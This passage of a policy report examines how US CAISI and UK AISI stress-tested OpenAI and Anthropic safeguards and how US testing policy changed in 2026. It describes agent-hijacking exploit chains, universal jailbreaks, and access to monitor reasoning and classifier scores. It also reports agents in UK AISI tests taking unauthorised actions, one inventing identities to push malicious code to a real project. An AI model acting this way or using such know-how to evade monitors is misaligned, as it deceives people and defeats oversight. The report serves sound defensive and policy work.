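OpenAI credits CAISI with the attack on ChatGPT Agent and UK AISI with separate work on safeguards against using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to help make biological weapons. NIST made this division less clear in September 2025 by writing that CAISI had done its evaluations in partnership with UK AISI.

NIST was summarising work at two companies. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two institutes tested the same Anthropic safeguards. CAISI and UK AISI had also developed hijacking attacks together before ChatGPT Agent came out, and some of that knowledge may have helped CAISI later. But OpenAI's account is more specific than NIST's, and UK AISI's own short statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model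 security*, does not claim any part in the exploit chain.

OpenAI worked with the two institutes on different terms.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the tests | Security of ChatGPT Agent | Safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 |
| Period | July 2025 | From May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August |
| Access | Early access to the product, then the released version | Prototype safeguards, models with guardrails removed, internal policies, the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors |
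| Contact with OpenAI | Frequency not published | Meetings about once a week |
| Findings | Two vulnerabilities and a working exploit chain | More than a dozen vulnerability reports |
| OpenAI's response | Fix within one business day | A series of changes to the product, its monitors and its enforcement of policy |

### How UK AISI tested the biological safeguards

Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a biological weapon faces several layers of protection. The model may refuse, a monitor may flag the conversation, and OpenAI may ban the account. An outsider whose attack fails often cannot tell which layer stopped it.

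OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers versions of the model without certain guardrails and let them have particular protections switched off, so they could study one layer of protection at a time. The testers could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's monitor models wrote while judging a conversation, and the internal guidance on what counted as misuse. OpenAI suspended account bans for them so that repeated failed attempts wouldn't end their access.

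UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards for a wide range of forbidden requests. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the prototype, and UK AISI attacked it again. The work was not tied to the launch of any one product.

OpenAI made engineering changes in response to some of UK AISI's reports and corrected how it enforced its policies in response to others. It also retrained some of its classifiers, the models that label text as harmful or harmless, and used the jailbreaks UK AISI had found to measure whether its monitors were improving. UK AISI also tested the complete product and, like CAISI, found faults in the product around the model. These were configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

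### Deep access

Drawing on this work, OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend giving government testers deep access. Anthropic gave the two institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, and models with protections ranging from none to full. It also shared design documents, a record of known vulnerabilities and the classifiers' real-time scores. The scores can show testers whether a revised attack came closer to succeeding, even if it still failed.

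CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent supports this lesson less strongly. The only special access OpenAI mentions is early use of the product. Aurascape and Zenity found serious flaws in OpenAI's agents with no reported inside access. Deep access probably saves time and matters most when the safeguards have many hidden layers, but skilled testers can find important flaws without it.

UK AISI's access also makes its results harder to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to reach, since they cannot read the monitors' reasoning or switch off account bans. Not all of UK AISI's dozen or more reports therefore describe attacks that criminals could practically use.

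Testing a model with its safeguards off can itself be dangerous, as UK AISI found in 2026 when it tested AI agents' hacking abilities with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In one run, an agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring.

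### Mixed expertise, repeated testing and fast feedback

The case for mixed expertise is stronger, because CAISI's attack required knowledge of both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents. The two software flaws looked useless without hijacking. Such expertise also exists outside government, since Zenity's attack combined the same two kinds of weakness.

Anthropic says governments also bring knowledge of intelligence work and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). That knowledge probably matters more for biological weapons, where some of the relevant information is secret, than for web security, where private companies employ many of the experts.

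Both companies also favour repeated testing over a single evaluation before launch. CAISI's change of mind about the two flaws supports this view, because if it had stopped at its first judgement, it would have recorded them as harmless bugs. As another example, Anthropic says that when the government testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded its standard detection, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that attack.

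The evidence that repeated testing strengthened OpenAI's biological safeguards is less direct. According to OpenAI, UK AISI believed the safeguards had improved substantially. By the end, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. The testers knew the system better by then, which should have made their job easier, so the added difficulty suggests progress. But OpenAI published no before-and-after figures. A developer that repeatedly fixes what one team finds may also be better defended against that team than against others.

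The last lesson is that engineers should hear about problems quickly. OpenAI met UK AISI about weekly, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with the institutes during critical phases. This contact lets engineers ask how an attack works before they try to stop it, and may help explain why OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Fast repairs are possible without it, though, since OpenAI was almost as quick to fix the flaw that Zenity reported through OpenAI's public programme.

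### Limits of the evidence

Companies took part voluntarily. OpenAI could decide which products the institutes tested, what access they had and when to end the work. It may therefore have shared internal details more willingly than it would have with a regulator that could punish it for what it revealed. But a company with something to hide could have declined to take part.

OpenAI wrote the main public account of the testing of its systems. Both governments referred readers to the companies' posts, and UK AISI's own statement did not repeat the favourable view that OpenAI attributed to the institute. The posts are still useful evidence because both companies admitted serious weaknesses and neither institute has disputed their accounts. But both companies had reason to present the work as a success, and readers cannot tell what they left out.

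Nobody has measured how much the institutes added to what private testers could have found. OpenAI had arranged more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, over three campaigns. Several cybersecurity organisations had also attacked ChatGPT Agent before its launch, yet CAISI still found two new flaws. This suggests CAISI contributed something, but OpenAI has not said what it asked the earlier testers to examine or how long they had. A fair comparison would give government and private teams the same access and time.

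Anthropic thinks public bug bounties and specialist teams complement each other. In its experience, bounties produce many varied reports from a large pool of people, while specialist teams are better at finding complex attacks that need deep technical knowledge. It did not publish the numbers behind this view.

### Wider agreements and fewer public reports

On 7 January 2026, NIST published a request for information about threats to AI agents, ways to test them, and safeguards for their use. Collins (2026) reports in *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* that replies were due by 9 March and were to support CAISI's work on guidelines. NIST named hijacking among the risks, along with backdoor attacks, which plant hidden triggers in a model, and data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from. It also noted that agents share the vulnerabilities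 of traditional software, which CAISI had combined with hijacking to attack ChatGPT Agent.

On 5 May, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in August 2024, which CAISI had since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

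By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST said developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 account mentions such access only for UK AISI. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations, if any, examined a finished product for flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent.

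*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, June 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The order might not have prevented a disclosure like the one about ChatGPT Agent, which CAISI left to OpenAI, but it made the public more dependent on what companies choose to publish.

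In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The tests measure the harm a model could do to other people's computers, whereas CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent looked for ways an attacker could take over the product. A model that is poor at hacking can still be easy to hijack, so a good result under the framework would be weak evidence that users' logged-in accounts are safe.

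The framework remains largely secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

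### Britain's access to American models

UK AISI had the deeper access at OpenAI in 2025, but it depended on the goodwill of foreign companies and, as became clear in September 2026, of their government. Early that month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models in future.

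Anthropic's reasons are unclear. It offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected organisations in the United States because the model can do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work. But as Ticong points out, it had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and still let UK AISI test it. The unauthorised actions during UK AISI's tests of Mythos 5 may have made Anthropic more cautious, though it has not said so.

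Pressure from Washington is another possible explanation. On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out" (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). If so, it may already have applied to Mythos 5.1. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That aim is reasonable if a model can find flaws in those systems, but the delay could leave British testers too little time to examine the model before release.

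The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that companies could again give UK AISI early access. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he was more cautious, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

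UK AISI can still find problems after release, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent, but by then users are exposed. Testing before release matters most for weaknesses that take weeks of retraining to reduce.

### CAISI and the White House

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The replacement was apparently Chris Fall, who was director when NIST announced the May agreements. The head of NIST has also been CAISI's acting director since that resignation.

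The White House took a larger role in running CAISI. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official said the move was needed because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

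Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials might politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Cairncross's position gives them some reason to worry, because his office had also asked companies to withhold models from British testers and refused to release documents about the testing framework. Officials would probably put the most pressure on findings that could delay an important model, and they have less reason to interfere when a company can fix a flaw in a day.

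Others argue that working closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. It would benefit from both, and ABC News reports that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the agency more funding and support. But more money would not resolve the critics' concern, because as long as CAISI publishes none of its research, outsiders have little chance of noticing whether anyone has changed its findings.

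The administration asked more of AI companies that autumn. In September, Trump called on them to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how the government would check that they did. On 9 October, his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. That requirement might not cover a case like ChatGPT Agent, in which testers found the flaws and no attack is known to have occurred.
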